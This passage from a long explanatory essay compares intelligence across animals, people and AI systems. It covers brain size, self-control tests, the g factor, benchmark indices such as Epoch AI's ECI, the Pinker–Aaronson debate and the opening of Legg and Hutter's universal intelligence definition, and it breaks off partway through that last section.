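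Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "cognition" means. *What is cognition?* (Bayne, Brainard and colleagues, 2019) gives the views of 11 researchers. Richard Byrne defines cognition as acquiring, storing, retrieving and processing information, whether consciously or not. He recommends studying all animals this way, and his definition does not exclude slime moulds. Lars Chittka, who studies bees, objects that such broad definitions let researchers suggest that plants think when the evidence shows only that plants process information. He thinks cognition requires processing that goes beyond reacting to present input, such as combining information from separate events to produce something new.

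The philosopher Tim Bayne sets a stricter standard, the use of concepts. A creature that can think "the lion wants to eat me" must also be able to think "I want to eat the lion", and to think of lions when none is around. These abilities would be hard to show in a slime mould.

But Chittka also accepts that no clear line separates cognition from simpler processes, since the same neural circuits can support both simple associations and basic logic. Where we start using the word "intelligence" is therefore partly a choice. Two people can disagree about whether a pea plant is slightly intelligent or not intelligent at all, and still agree that it ranks below a bee. Their disagreement matters only for claims that depend on where zero intelligence lies on the scale.

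### Brain size and neuron counts

Brain size alone is an unreliable measure of intelligence across species. A cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, but according to Scientific American, cows are no smarter than mice. A larger body has more skin to monitor and more muscle to control, so part of a large brain is used for tasks that have little to do with intelligence.

The encephalization quotient is meant to correct for this. Across many mammals, brain mass grows roughly with body mass to the power of ¾, so a mammal 16 times as heavy as another should have a brain about 8 times as heavy. The quotient is an animal's actual brain mass divided by the mass expected for its body size. Humans score 7.5, bottlenose dolphins 5.3, some monkeys up to 4.8 and oxen 0.5.

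These values look plausible, but the quotient depends on body size as well as brain size. A dog that doubled its weight by overeating would lose about 40% of its quotient without becoming less intelligent. Chimpanzees score around 2.5 by common estimates, well below the highest-scoring monkeys, but usually do at least as well on problem-solving tests.

Counting neurons avoids this difficulty and reveals differences that can't be seen from brain size alone. When brain mass doubles from one primate species to another, the number of neurons roughly doubles too. In rodents it rises by only about 60%, because rodent neurons are larger and further apart in bigger brains. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing tens of kilograms. Gogola and colleagues report that bird brains contain about twice as many neurons as primate brains of similar size.

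The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth told Scientific American that only the number of neurons in the cortex, together with their speed, correlates tightly with intelligence across species. The cortex is the brain's folded outer layer. Counting only its neurons explains why elephants are not more intelligent than people despite having more neurons overall. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but *The Physical Limits to Genius*, a later version of the Scientific American article, reports that 97% of them are in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement.

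A 2014 study of the long-finned pilot whale found about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, roughly twice the human number. Either the whale is far more intelligent than its behaviour has shown, or the number of cortical neurons is a poor guide to intelligence when comparing distantly related species. Roth could answer that a whale's neurons are slower and further apart, but then the number of neurons is not enough on its own, and someone has to decide how to weigh speed against it.

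Insects also complicate the link between brain size and intelligence. Their brains have a tiny fraction of the neurons in a human brain, yet Dornhaus notes in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”* that researchers have struggled to name a type of cognitive skill that humans have and insects lack altogether. People are far better at abstract thought and language, but insects can generalise, learn from one another and use tools to some extent. Gogola and colleagues conclude that brain size is a useful measure mainly within a species or between very similar ones.

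### The self-control tests

In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues published the largest study to give many species the same tests. They gave 567 animals from 36 species two tasks, both of which required resisting an obvious but useless action.

In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at the open end. The experimenter then replaces the tube with a transparent one. The animal can now see the food and has to resist reaching straight for it, because the wall of the tube is in the way. In the A-not-B task, an animal repeatedly finds food under container A. It then watches the experimenter move the food to container B and has to search there instead of under A.

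Absolute brain volume predicted success best. Brain size relative to body mass predicted success significantly among primates but not across all species, and social group size was not a strong predictor. Great apes did best overall, but 23 of the 36 species were primates and only seven were birds.

Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, repeated the cylinder task with 25 birds of the crow family, giving each bird ten trials. The table compares their results with some of the earlier ones.

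| Species | Correct first reaches | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368 cm³ |
| Raven | 100% | 15 cm³ |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5 cm³ |
| Coyote | 95% | 85 cm³ |
| Gorilla | 94% | 490 cm³ |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7 cm³ |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89 cm³ |
| Grey wolf | 77% | 127 cm³ |

Jackdaws did slightly better than gorillas, though their brains are about one ninety-fourth of the size. Among birds, larger brains still went with better scores, so the original link between brain size and scores may hold within a group of related animals but not between groups. There are exceptions even among related animals, since coyotes did far better than wolves, which have larger brains.

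The task also has a maximum score, which ravens and chimpanzees both reached, so their equal scores do not show that they are equally good at resisting impulses, let alone equally intelligent.

Low scores are also hard to interpret. Kabadayi and colleagues reanalysed the earlier bird data and found that four of the seven species improved over the ten trials. These four may have been learning about transparent surfaces, which the crows, ravens and jackdaws already knew about from earlier experiments and toys. Parrots are among the best animals at waiting for a better reward, yet they do badly on the cylinder task, so *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* questions the task as well as the parrots' ability.

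*Self-control has a social role in primates* (2025) uses the A-not-B task to draw a very different conclusion from the same data. It finds that only monkeys and apes beat chance on the task, and that larger brains were associated with better scores only in those groups. But each animal had a single trial, nine of the species never took the test, and very few of those tested were birds. New Caledonian crows do better on this task after being trained to follow human hands, so an animal may fail because it was not watching the experimenter's hand.

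It is also unclear what either task measures. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of “self-control”*, doubts that the results explain how self-control evolved, because real self-control means turning down a reward now for a better one later. Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, reviewed 143 papers and found that many such tests have not been shown to measure what they are meant to or to give the same result when repeated. Results from different tests of inhibition also often conflict, and researchers still debate whether inhibition is one ability or several.

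### Macphail's null hypothesis

If a monkey solves a puzzle and a fish does not, the monkey may be more intelligent, but it may also have better eyesight, care more about the food or have hands that make the right move easier. The psychologist Euan Macphail called these other factors "contextual variables". In the 1980s, he reviewed the evidence and found that they could explain every difference in performance between species. He proposed that, apart from humans, there are "no differences, either qualitative or quantitative, among vertebrates" in intelligence. He thought that humans differed because they alone have a special capacity for language.

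If Macphail was right, a scale of vertebrate intelligence has only two positions, one for humans and one for all other vertebrates. The published replies were mostly hostile. One pair of critics called his hypothesis "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition" (quoted in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*).

More than 30 years later, Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021) gathered new replies in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*. Nearly all the contributors agreed with Macphail that species do not differ in kind, since abilities that people once thought unique to primates, such as planning and handling numbers, have turned up in birds, fish and other animals. Most disagreed with him about differences of degree, which for Macphail included both faster learning and better final performance. Birds and primates often end up equally good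 at a task, but species seem to differ in how quickly they learn it and how flexibly they use what they have learned.

One way to answer Macphail is to compare how each species does on different kinds of problem. *Arthropod Intelligence?* cites experiments in which animals sorted pictures into categories. In some problems a single feature determined the category, so the animals could ignore the rest. Monkeys learned these problems faster than ones that required combining two features, while pigeons learned both kinds at about the same speed. Poor eyesight or a lack of hunger should slow an animal on both kinds, so neither easily explains why only the monkeys learned the single-feature problems faster. The result suggests a real difference in how monkeys and pigeons learn, but it doesn't show that either is more intelligent overall.

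Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue from research on birds that species do differ in intelligence. They and other contributors recommend statistical methods that distinguish evidence that species are equal from a lack of evidence. For example, if seven of ten crows and five of ten pigeons solve a puzzle, the sample is too small to show whether the two species are equally able or very different. Thomas Zentall, in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, doubts that anyone can prove Macphail wrong, because a critic can always suggest another contextual variable that the experimenters failed to match.

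This difficulty is greatest for animals least like us. Octopuses fail some laboratory tasks, but Gogola and colleagues suggest that the tasks may not suit an animal with such different senses and motives. A bare tank may also suppress the flexible behaviour the tests are meant to detect. Ferrets do not use their paws for complicated handling, so a puzzle that requires tools would be a poor test of their reasoning.

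### Whether one scale can hold them

Even perfectly fair tests would probably not produce a single ranking. Dornhaus reports that one cognitive skill is a poor predictor of others. The reed warbler, for example, can spot a cuckoo's egg that looks almost exactly like its own, but it feeds a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like its own. An average of the two skills would depend on the weight given to each.

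The disadvantages of breadth may outweigh its benefits. Some desert bees feed only on one species of cactus and seem to recognise its flowers without learning. A bumblebee can learn to feed from almost any flower, but it wastes time and makes mistakes while learning. Where the cactus is plentiful every year, the specialist probably makes better decisions about food. Under the integration definition, the bumblebee still ranks higher because it can use more diverse information. It also ranks higher for Gogola and colleagues, who adopt Legg and Hutter's definition and argue that excelling in one narrow area is not enough. A scientist who thinks every species is equally intelligent in its own niche would reject that ranking.

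Some pairs of organisms are easy to rank. A crow can do nearly everything a slime mould can and much more, so it ranks higher on almost any set of tasks. A crow and an octopus are much harder to compare. Humans rank at or near the top on most sets of tasks, but not on every task. A Clark's nutcracker, for example, finds thousands of buried seed stores months after making them, which few people could do without notes. A single scale can therefore order all these organisms loosely, with many pairs left undecided, but it cannot show how much more intelligent one species is than another.

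### The physical limits of brains

Every brain is made of cells that need energy and space. Scientific American describes several resource limits that follow from this.

Energy is the most obvious constraint. The human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the calories a resting adult burns, and in newborns the share is about 65%. Most of this energy goes on communication. William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated in 2021 that long-distance signalling in the human cortex uses about 35 times as much energy as computation.

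The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that the calories apes could get from food limited the size of their brains. Gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees have 20 to 40 billion neurons and may need to spend up to eight hours a day foraging. In her view, our ancestors could support more neurons only after they began to cook, which releases more calories from the same food. She dates this to about 1.5 million years ago, but clear archaeological evidence of regular cooking is much more recent, so the timing is uncertain. If she is right, a new technology, cooking, has raised the limit on brain size once.

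Wiring becomes a problem as a brain grows. If every neuron were connected to a fixed share of all the others, a brain with 100 times as many neurons would need 10,000 times as many connections. Large brains need fewer than this because they are divided into specialised areas, with many connections inside each area and few between them. Even so, wiring takes up a larger share of the volume in larger brains.

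Longer connections also delay signals, which take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. Wider nerve fibres carry signals faster, but doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and makes its signals only about 40% faster. If this pattern continues, doubling the speed requires a fibre four times as wide, which uses four times as much energy.

Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but they are less reliable. Neurons signal using ion channels, valves that heat can open or shut at random. With many channels, the errors largely cancel out, but halving the noise takes four times as many channels. If each channel is independently open half the time, the share that is open typically varies by about 10 percentage points with 25 channels and by 5 with 100. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that fibres narrower than about 150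 to 200 nanometres are too noisy to use, because a single channel opening at random can set off a false signal. The thinnest fibres in the brain are already close to that size.

Laughlin nevertheless doubts that brains have a hard limit comparable to the speed of light, and expects diminishing returns from further brain tissue instead. Roth gives a different reason to think that brains are near their best. The circuits for vision, smell and navigation have much the same basic arrangement in honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals, which suggests that evolution has reached a design with little room for improvement. But that design would be the best only for living cells under the pressures those animals faced. Evolution favours reproduction, so brains stop evolving to be larger when the need for extra food reduces reproduction more than the extra intelligence increases it. This may happen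 well before brains reach a physical limit.

Some of the evidence linking brain wiring to human intelligence has also weakened. Small studies cited in Scientific American found that people with shorter paths between brain areas had higher IQs or better working memory. But in 2018, Johann Kruschwitz and colleagues found no link between intelligence and the overall efficiency of brain networks in more than 1,000 people. How quickly people can act on information may depend more on how the brain organises its work. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025) estimate that people's actions, from typing to playing video games, express only about 10 bits of information per second, while their senses take in about a billion. They do not think that slow or noisy neurons explain the gap, and suggest that people are slow partly because they can pursue only one train of thought at a time.

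### From brains to machines

Several of these limits apply only to something that grows inside a body, so they do not apply to machines.

| Constraint | Brains | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Must fit through a birth canal and into a skull | Can fill a building or several |
| Energy | About 20 watts, from food | Depends on cost, power supply and cooling |
| Signal speed | Up to about 100 metres per second | A large fraction of the speed of light |
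| Noise | Ion channels open and close at random | Small parts also fail, but engineers can add error correction |
| Redesign | Evolution has to modify existing parts | Engineers can start again |

The speed of a signal depends heavily on the material that carries it. A fast nerve signal crosses 10 centimetres of brain in about a thousandth of a second. In that time, light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres, so a machine that wide could have the same internal delay as a human brain. Delay would still limit the machine's size, because no signal can travel faster than light.

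The trade-off between noise, energy and size also applies to any information processor. In 2011, Scientific American warned that transistors smaller than about 10 nanometres would behave unpredictably because a single stray atom of boron could change how they work. Manufacturers add boron to silicon to control its electrical properties. Engineers have since eased the problem with transistors that need few or no added atoms in the part that switches. Evolution could not have redesigned the neuron in this way. Computers have their own physical limits, but we cannot infer them from the width of a nerve fibre.

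In machines, as in brains, greater size does not guarantee better decisions. A cow has about 100 times as many neurons as a mouse but is not much more intelligent, because much of a larger brain is used to control a larger body and carry signals between distant regions. A data centre has no body to control, but it also spends much of its time and energy moving data between chips. Whether a machine with a million times the hardware of a brain made better decisions would depend on how well it organised that hardware.

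## The general factor in human and AI test scores

Intelligence is easier to compare between people than between species, because adults who share a language can read the same questions, understand what counts as a correct answer and write it down. Psychologists have tested millions of people and repeatedly found that those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

### How one factor summarises many tests

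Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904, and psychologists now call it the positive manifold. Gignac and Szodorai put the average correlation between different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Suppose a psychologist gives four tests to a large group of adults and finds these correlations.

| | Vocabulary | Pattern puzzles | Arithmetic | Digit span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
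| Pattern puzzles | | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Arithmetic | | | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit span | | | | 1 |

Spearman proposed that one hidden quantity, *g*, could account for all such correlations. If the tests share nothing else, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their own correlations with *g*, which psychologists call loadings. Multiplying vocabulary's correlations with puzzles and arithmetic, and then dividing by the correlation between puzzles and arithmetic, leaves the square of the vocabulary loading:

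0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64

Vocabulary therefore has a loading of 0.8. Dividing its correlations with the other tests by 0.8 gives loadings of 0.7 for puzzles, 0.6 for arithmetic and 0.5 for digit span, a test of how many digits a person can repeat. Multiplying pairs of these loadings also gives the correct values for the two correlations that the calculation did not use, 0.35 and 0.30. Real data don't fit this neatly, so researchers use a computer to find the loadings that fit best.

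Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance that *g* accounts for. In this example the average share is about 44%, and Gignac and Szodorai report 35 to 50% for real IQ tests. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, including some that is specific to a single test. It gives 57% for the same table, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

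Each test is a cue to a person's *g*, just as sight and touch were cues to the height of the ridge. With ideal weights, which are larger for tests with higher loadings, the combined score in this example would have a correlation of about 0.89 with *g*.

But *g* describes differences within a group, so it doesn't measure how able the group is as a whole. If everyone's marks rose by 20 points, every correlation would stay the same. Researchers have also found general factors in dogs, deer and orangutans, but scores on the dog factor and the human factor don't place dogs and people on a common scale.

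### Why an IQ of 10,000 has no meaning

The maker of an IQ test first gives it to a sample of the population, then uses the results to convert ranks within an age group into IQs. By convention, IQs follow a normal distribution with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

| IQ | How many people score higher |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 2 |
| 115 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 1 in 740 |
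| 160 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 195 | 1 in 8 billion |

On this scale, the highest-ranking person alive would have an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 10,000 is 660 standard deviations above the average. The population needed to expect one person with that score is a number with more than 94,000 digits, and no population that large could exist. An older formula divided a child's "mental age" by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. Under that formula, a ten-year-old with an IQ of 10,000 would think like a typical 1,000-year-old, and nobody knows how a 1,000-year-old would think.

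A machine could still be vastly more capable than any person, but IQ scores can't represent the difference. They don't even show large improvements in people, because test makers keep resetting the average to 100. Americans' performance on IQ tests rose by about three points per decade for much of the twentieth century, and the resetting kept that rise out of the average score.

Real tests reach their limits well below 195. The fourth edition of Wechsler's adult test, published in 2008, has a maximum score of 160. Its sample had at most 200 people in each age group, and the best of 200 people has an IQ of roughly 140, so scores above that depend on statistical extrapolation.

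Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a set of 36 pattern puzzles, cannot rank people who solve all of them, just as the cylinder task could not rank animals with perfect scores. Psychologists call this a ceiling effect. The test maker can raise the ceiling by adding harder questions, but a question that nobody in the sample can answer does not help rank the people in it.

### What *g* might be

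In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes *g* as a statistic from *g* as something in the mind. Few researchers doubt the statistic, because the correlations appear in test after test, but they disagree about why.

On one view, *g* is a cause. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, and the psychologist Arthur Jensen suggested it might reflect the speed or efficiency of the brain. People who need less time to see which of two lines is longer do tend to score higher on complex tests. The correlation between time and score is about −0.5, which accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in scores.

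Other researchers regard *g* as a summary, like a country's average income, which is useful for comparing countries but doesn't determine what anyone earns. General ability could also emerge because separate abilities help one another develop. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier.

A third explanation is that different tests draw on some of the same mental processes. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that this alone can produce positive correlations. If there are 100 small processes that vary independently from person to person, and each test uses 50 of them at random, any two tests will share about 25 and correlate at about 0.5. This matches the usual correlation between human test scores, even though no single general ability is involved.

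A table of correlations can't show which of the three explanations is right, because all three can produce the same numbers. Training studies show that one score can rise a lot without the others rising. Gignac and Szodorai describe two students who practised repeating digits for about 250 hours, after which one could repeat 68 digits and the other 82, compared with seven for a typical adult. In another study, people who practised with digits did not improve with letters, so practice of this kind evidently did not raise a general ability.

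Any upper bound on intelligence would depend on what explains *g*. If *g* were mainly the speed of nerve signals, a limit on that speed would limit every mental ability. If *g* comes from many overlapping processes, each may have its own limit, and raising one limit would improve scores only on tests that use that process.

### Integration across the brain

In 2007, the neuroscientists Rex Jung and Richard Haier proposed the parieto-frontal integration theory, based on 37 brain-imaging studies. In their account, areas at the back and sides of the brain first process what a person sees and hears. The parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the head, combines and interprets this information. The frontal cortex then compares possible solutions, and a region called the anterior cingulate helps to select a response and suppress the alternatives. Nerve fibres connect all these areas. Jung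 and Haier attribute differences in intelligence between people to differences in how well this network works.

Their theory is close to the integration definition because it traces *g* to how the brain combines information to choose a response. Some of the best evidence for it comes from studies of brain damage, which are more informative about causes than scans of healthy brains. In 2010, Jan Gläscher and colleagues studied 241 patients with brain injuries and found that lower *g* was associated with damage to a limited set of frontal and parietal areas and to the fibres that connect them.

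The imaging evidence is less consistent. In 2015, Ulrike Basten and colleagues combined earlier studies and found that intelligence was related to brain activity in frontal and parietal areas, much as Jung and Haier would expect. But brain structure was related to intelligence in different areas. Many of the early studies were also small, and in 2022 Scott Marek and colleagues showed that studies often need thousands of participants to find reliable links between brain scans and behaviour.

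Later theories give less importance to particular brain areas. Aron Barbey's 2018 network neuroscience theory attributes *g* to how flexibly the whole brain can reorganise its connections for a new task. In the same year, Julien Dubois and colleagues used patterns of brain activity in 884 resting adults to predict their *g*. The predictions accounted for about 20% of the variation, and the information that helped predict *g* was spread across the brain. This fits Barbey's theory, but about 80% of the variation remains unexplained, and predicting *g* does not show what causes it. The large study of brain networks in the previous section also counts against the simplest version of the theory, because it found no link between intelligence and overall network efficiency.

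There is therefore good evidence that *g* depends on a widespread network, but weaker evidence that some people's networks work better because they integrate information better. The differences could also come from the network's speed or its number of cells.

### The same method applied to language models

Researchers have looked for a general factor in AI by treating each language model as a person and each benchmark, or standard AI test, as a mental test. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near copies, leaving 591. Scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning were all positively correlated with one another, with an average correlation of 0.73, well above the human average.

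Gignac and Szodorai describe a smaller 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues. Four works from 2026 have since added to the evidence: *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Krakauer's paper, and Kearns's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

| Study | Models | Tests or measures | Result |
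|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three related factors; average correlation 0.56 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor explains 66% of variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor explains 75% |
| *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* | 14 | 950 | First principal component explains 80%, against 9% by chance |
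| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First principal component explains 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Five factors; average correlation 0.64 |

These results show that language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. But a strong general factor can have a simple cause other than a shared ability. If we gave children aged five to fifteen a vocabulary test, a running race and an arithmetic test, the scores would all correlate, because older children tend to do better on all three.

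Release date has a similar effect in AI, because developers try to make new models better than old ones in every way they can. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from his data, the first component explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%. The trend therefore makes the factor look stronger but doesn't fully explain it, at least in his small sample.

Model size might also explain the general factor in AI test scores. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a model's general score correlated at 0.54 with its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. Kearns found that the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when he controlled for the number of parameters. When he included size in his statistical model as an influence on several separate abilities, the dominant factor disappeared.

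The remaining correlation of 0.48 is about the same as in people, but it may still come from training. Models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training text, and many models learned from largely the same internet text. To test this objection properly, researchers would have to train many models themselves, varying size and training data separately, and see which correlations remain.

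The tests may also make the factor look stronger than it is. Ilić and Gignac point out that their 12 tests cover a narrower range than a good IQ test and include no spatial problems. Many of the tests have hundreds of questions, far more than a person could answer before tiring, which reduces random error and strengthens the correlations. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63.

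Krakauer argues that AI models have recently become more specialised. On five benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 77% among those from the following six months. Each group had only seven models, so the decline is uncertain. After removing the general factor, he also finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, which he takes as a sign that models give up one ability for another. But removing a shared factor from five tests arithmetically makes the remaining correlations average about −0.25, and his average is −0.24, so the negative correlations are weak evidence of a trade-off.

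### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the approach, which they tested on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assume that each model has a capability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. The predicted score is

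score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half the questions right. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Here are the predicted scores on two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.2.

| Model's capability | Benchmark of difficulty 140 | Benchmark of difficulty 165 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 12% | 0.1% |
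| 150 | 88% | 5% |
| 160 | 98% | 27% |
| 170 | 99.8% | 73% |

The easier benchmark clearly separates the first two models but, because of the ceiling effect, barely distinguishes the last two. The harder one does the opposite, so it helps to combine benchmarks. The researchers can use models tested on both to work out how much harder one is than the other, and then compare two models that have never taken the same test.

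A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predictions match the real scores as closely as possible. The data cannot determine where the scale starts or how large its units are, because the predictions stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes two anchors, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that these two scores have no margin of error, and that the uncertainty of every other score is relative to them.

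In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI scores GPT-4 (March 2023) at 125.8 and o1 (December 2024) at 142.3. The highest score by September 2026 was 167, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026). That is 17 points above GPT-5, slightly less than the distance between the scale's two anchors. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so this gap does not mean that GPT-6 Astra is 11% more intelligent than GPT-5.

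Epoch AI notes that the ECI has no maximum, like Elo ratings in chess. But anyone can turn a bounded test into an unbounded scale. For example, on a driving theory test with 50 questions, we could replace each learner's chance of answering correctly with the logarithm of the odds. A chance of 50% becomes 0, 99% becomes 4.6 and 99.99% becomes 9.2. The new scale has no maximum, although nobody can get more than 50 questions right. The ECI formula uses the same kind of curve to relate capability to benchmark scores. If a model got every question right on every benchmark, the data would set no upper limit on its capability, even though it had only passed a finite set of tests.

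ECI scores therefore have no maximum because of how the formula works, so the lack of a maximum doesn't show whether ability has a bound. Researchers can support ever higher ECI scores with evidence only while they can find harder questions and check the answers.

The size of the units is also partly a matter of choice. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But when the index was new, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task that a model can complete half the time. On that basis, four gains of 5 points on the ECI would be a sixteenfold increase in time horizon, so progress that looks steady on the ECI can look accelerating when measured by time horizon.

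*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* compares two ways of building a single capability scale. The two scales ranked its 14 models almost identically, but one placed the four strongest models within 0.13 of one another, while the other spread them over 0.42. We can therefore trust the order of the models more than the distances between them.

Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully describe a model's abilities. Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and lower on one that required working with images. Some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A highly specialised system may get a low ECI score even if it is the best in its field.

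### Measuring ability on new problems

High scores on familiar kinds of test may reflect practice as well as intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai try to separate the two by defining intelligence in a measurable way, as the "maximal capacity to complete a novel standardized task with veridical scoring". "Veridical scoring" means marking answers against a standard that experts agree on. The definition covers both people, who complete the task with perceptual and cognitive processes, and machines, which use algorithms.

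Scoring is the easiest of these conditions to meet, at least for problems with a correct answer. Standardisation is harder because developers often test their models with different instructions and settings. Researchers can solve this by testing all the models themselves.

Familiarity with the test is a much bigger problem. Even people who retake Raven's matrices improve by about two questions each time, apparently because they learn how the test works rather than because they reason better. An AI system may have trained on thousands of similar puzzles, or on the test questions themselves. Researchers can write new problems, as Chollet does for his ARC tests, but the type of task is not new just because the material is, as with Laubrock's unpublished texts.

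A tester also cannot be sure of finding a system's maximal capacity. People may not try their hardest, and a model may do better with clearer instructions, more computing time or a calculator. Krakauer compares testing a model without its tools to testing a literate person without letting them write. If a model fails, the tester knows only that it failed under those conditions. Its best performance so far is a minimum estimate of what it can do.

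So the definition allows a fair comparison on a particular new task under stated conditions. It doesn't provide a common unit for comparing scores across tasks, and its only maximum is a perfect score on that task.

Gignac and Szodorai also define AGI unusually, as the variance that AI systems' scores share across many different tasks. On this definition, AGI belongs to a group of systems, because correlations between tasks can't be calculated from one system's scores. A machine that outperformed people at everything could not show AGI on its own. Weak models could show it as a group if those that scored higher on one task also tended to score higher on the others. This matches how psychologists use *g*, but it makes the term useless for describing how capable a particular machine is.

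### Pinker and Aaronson

In 2022, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated whether intelligence is a single quantity that engineers can keep increasing. Aaronson published both sides in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022).

Pinker accepts *g* as a useful summary and compares it to horsepower, which describes a car without explaining how it moves. But he rejects the idea of a general power to solve any problem. He defines intelligence as something like "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment", which is close to the integration definition. A basketball strategy that is smart for a team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expects "better and better gadgets" and no all-powerful superintelligence.

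Aaronson admits he has no principled definition of general intelligence, but argues that he doesn't need one. He imagines a computer that simulates Albert Einstein's brain a thousand times faster than the original. With Einstein's knowledge from 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson then adds simulations of other great thinkers and thousands of copies that work together. He thinks almost anyone would call the result superintelligent.

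Pinker replies that Einstein was not brilliant at everything, and that thinking faster helps little with some problems. Suppose a theory consists of a series of yes-or-no choices, and a scientist has to try every combination. Each extra choice doubles the work, so a thousandfold increase in speed allows only about ten more choices. Scientists also have to wait for experiments. If a project needs nine years of experiments and one year of thought, thinking a thousand times faster reduces the total from ten years to just over nine.

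Aaronson answers that the first objection misses his point, because the simulation would have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts and so would not try every combination. He chose extra speed only because it is clearly possible if a computer can simulate a brain at all. His reply seems right, but it doesn't answer the objection about experiments, and Aaronson accepts that his simulated Einstein would have to wait for experimental results.

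The two positions are more compatible than they look. The simulated Einstein could do everything the real one could, only sooner, so it would rank above him no matter how we weighted different abilities. We can accept this without believing intelligence is a single quantity. But the example does not show that intelligence can increase forever, since a thousandfold gain in speed is finite and any computer has resource limits. Pinker's argument gives a reason to doubt that one system could be the best possible at every goal, but no reason to think people are near the limit for any of them.

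People now routinely use language models to answer email and write legal briefs, though Pinker observed that nobody was using GPT-3 for either, except to show what it could do. Legg and Hutter published a mathematical definition of general intelligence in 2007 that covers every goal and environment a computer can represent, though Pinker later wrote that no logician had ever set out what general intelligence would ideally consist of.

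## Universal intelligence and its theoretical maximum

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for this ability gives any agent, whether an insect, a person or a program, a single number called the Legg–Hutter score. Unlike an IQ, the score doesn't depend on how anyone else performs, and it has a maximum that no agent could exceed.

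### Agents, environments and rewards

The formula models every problem as an agent acting in an environment, which returns an observation and a reward after each action. An agent can be anything that chooses its next action based on what has happened so far. Its goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but the environment determines what earns a reward, so the same framework covers winning a game, finding food and solving an equation. The agent doesn't need to understand instructions, because rewards can teach it what to do, much as treats teach a dog.

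In one of the paper's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the chance of one head is a half, and the chances of no heads and two heads are a quarter each, so the best strategy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, another guess may be better, and a good agent works out which guess is best from the results.

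Ranking agents by their total reward can give different results depending on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round and sticks to it. Another experiments for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 per round, and then earns 1 per round. After 100 rounds, the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. To avoid choosing a time limit, Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. In the coin game, for example, a correct guess could earn 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on.

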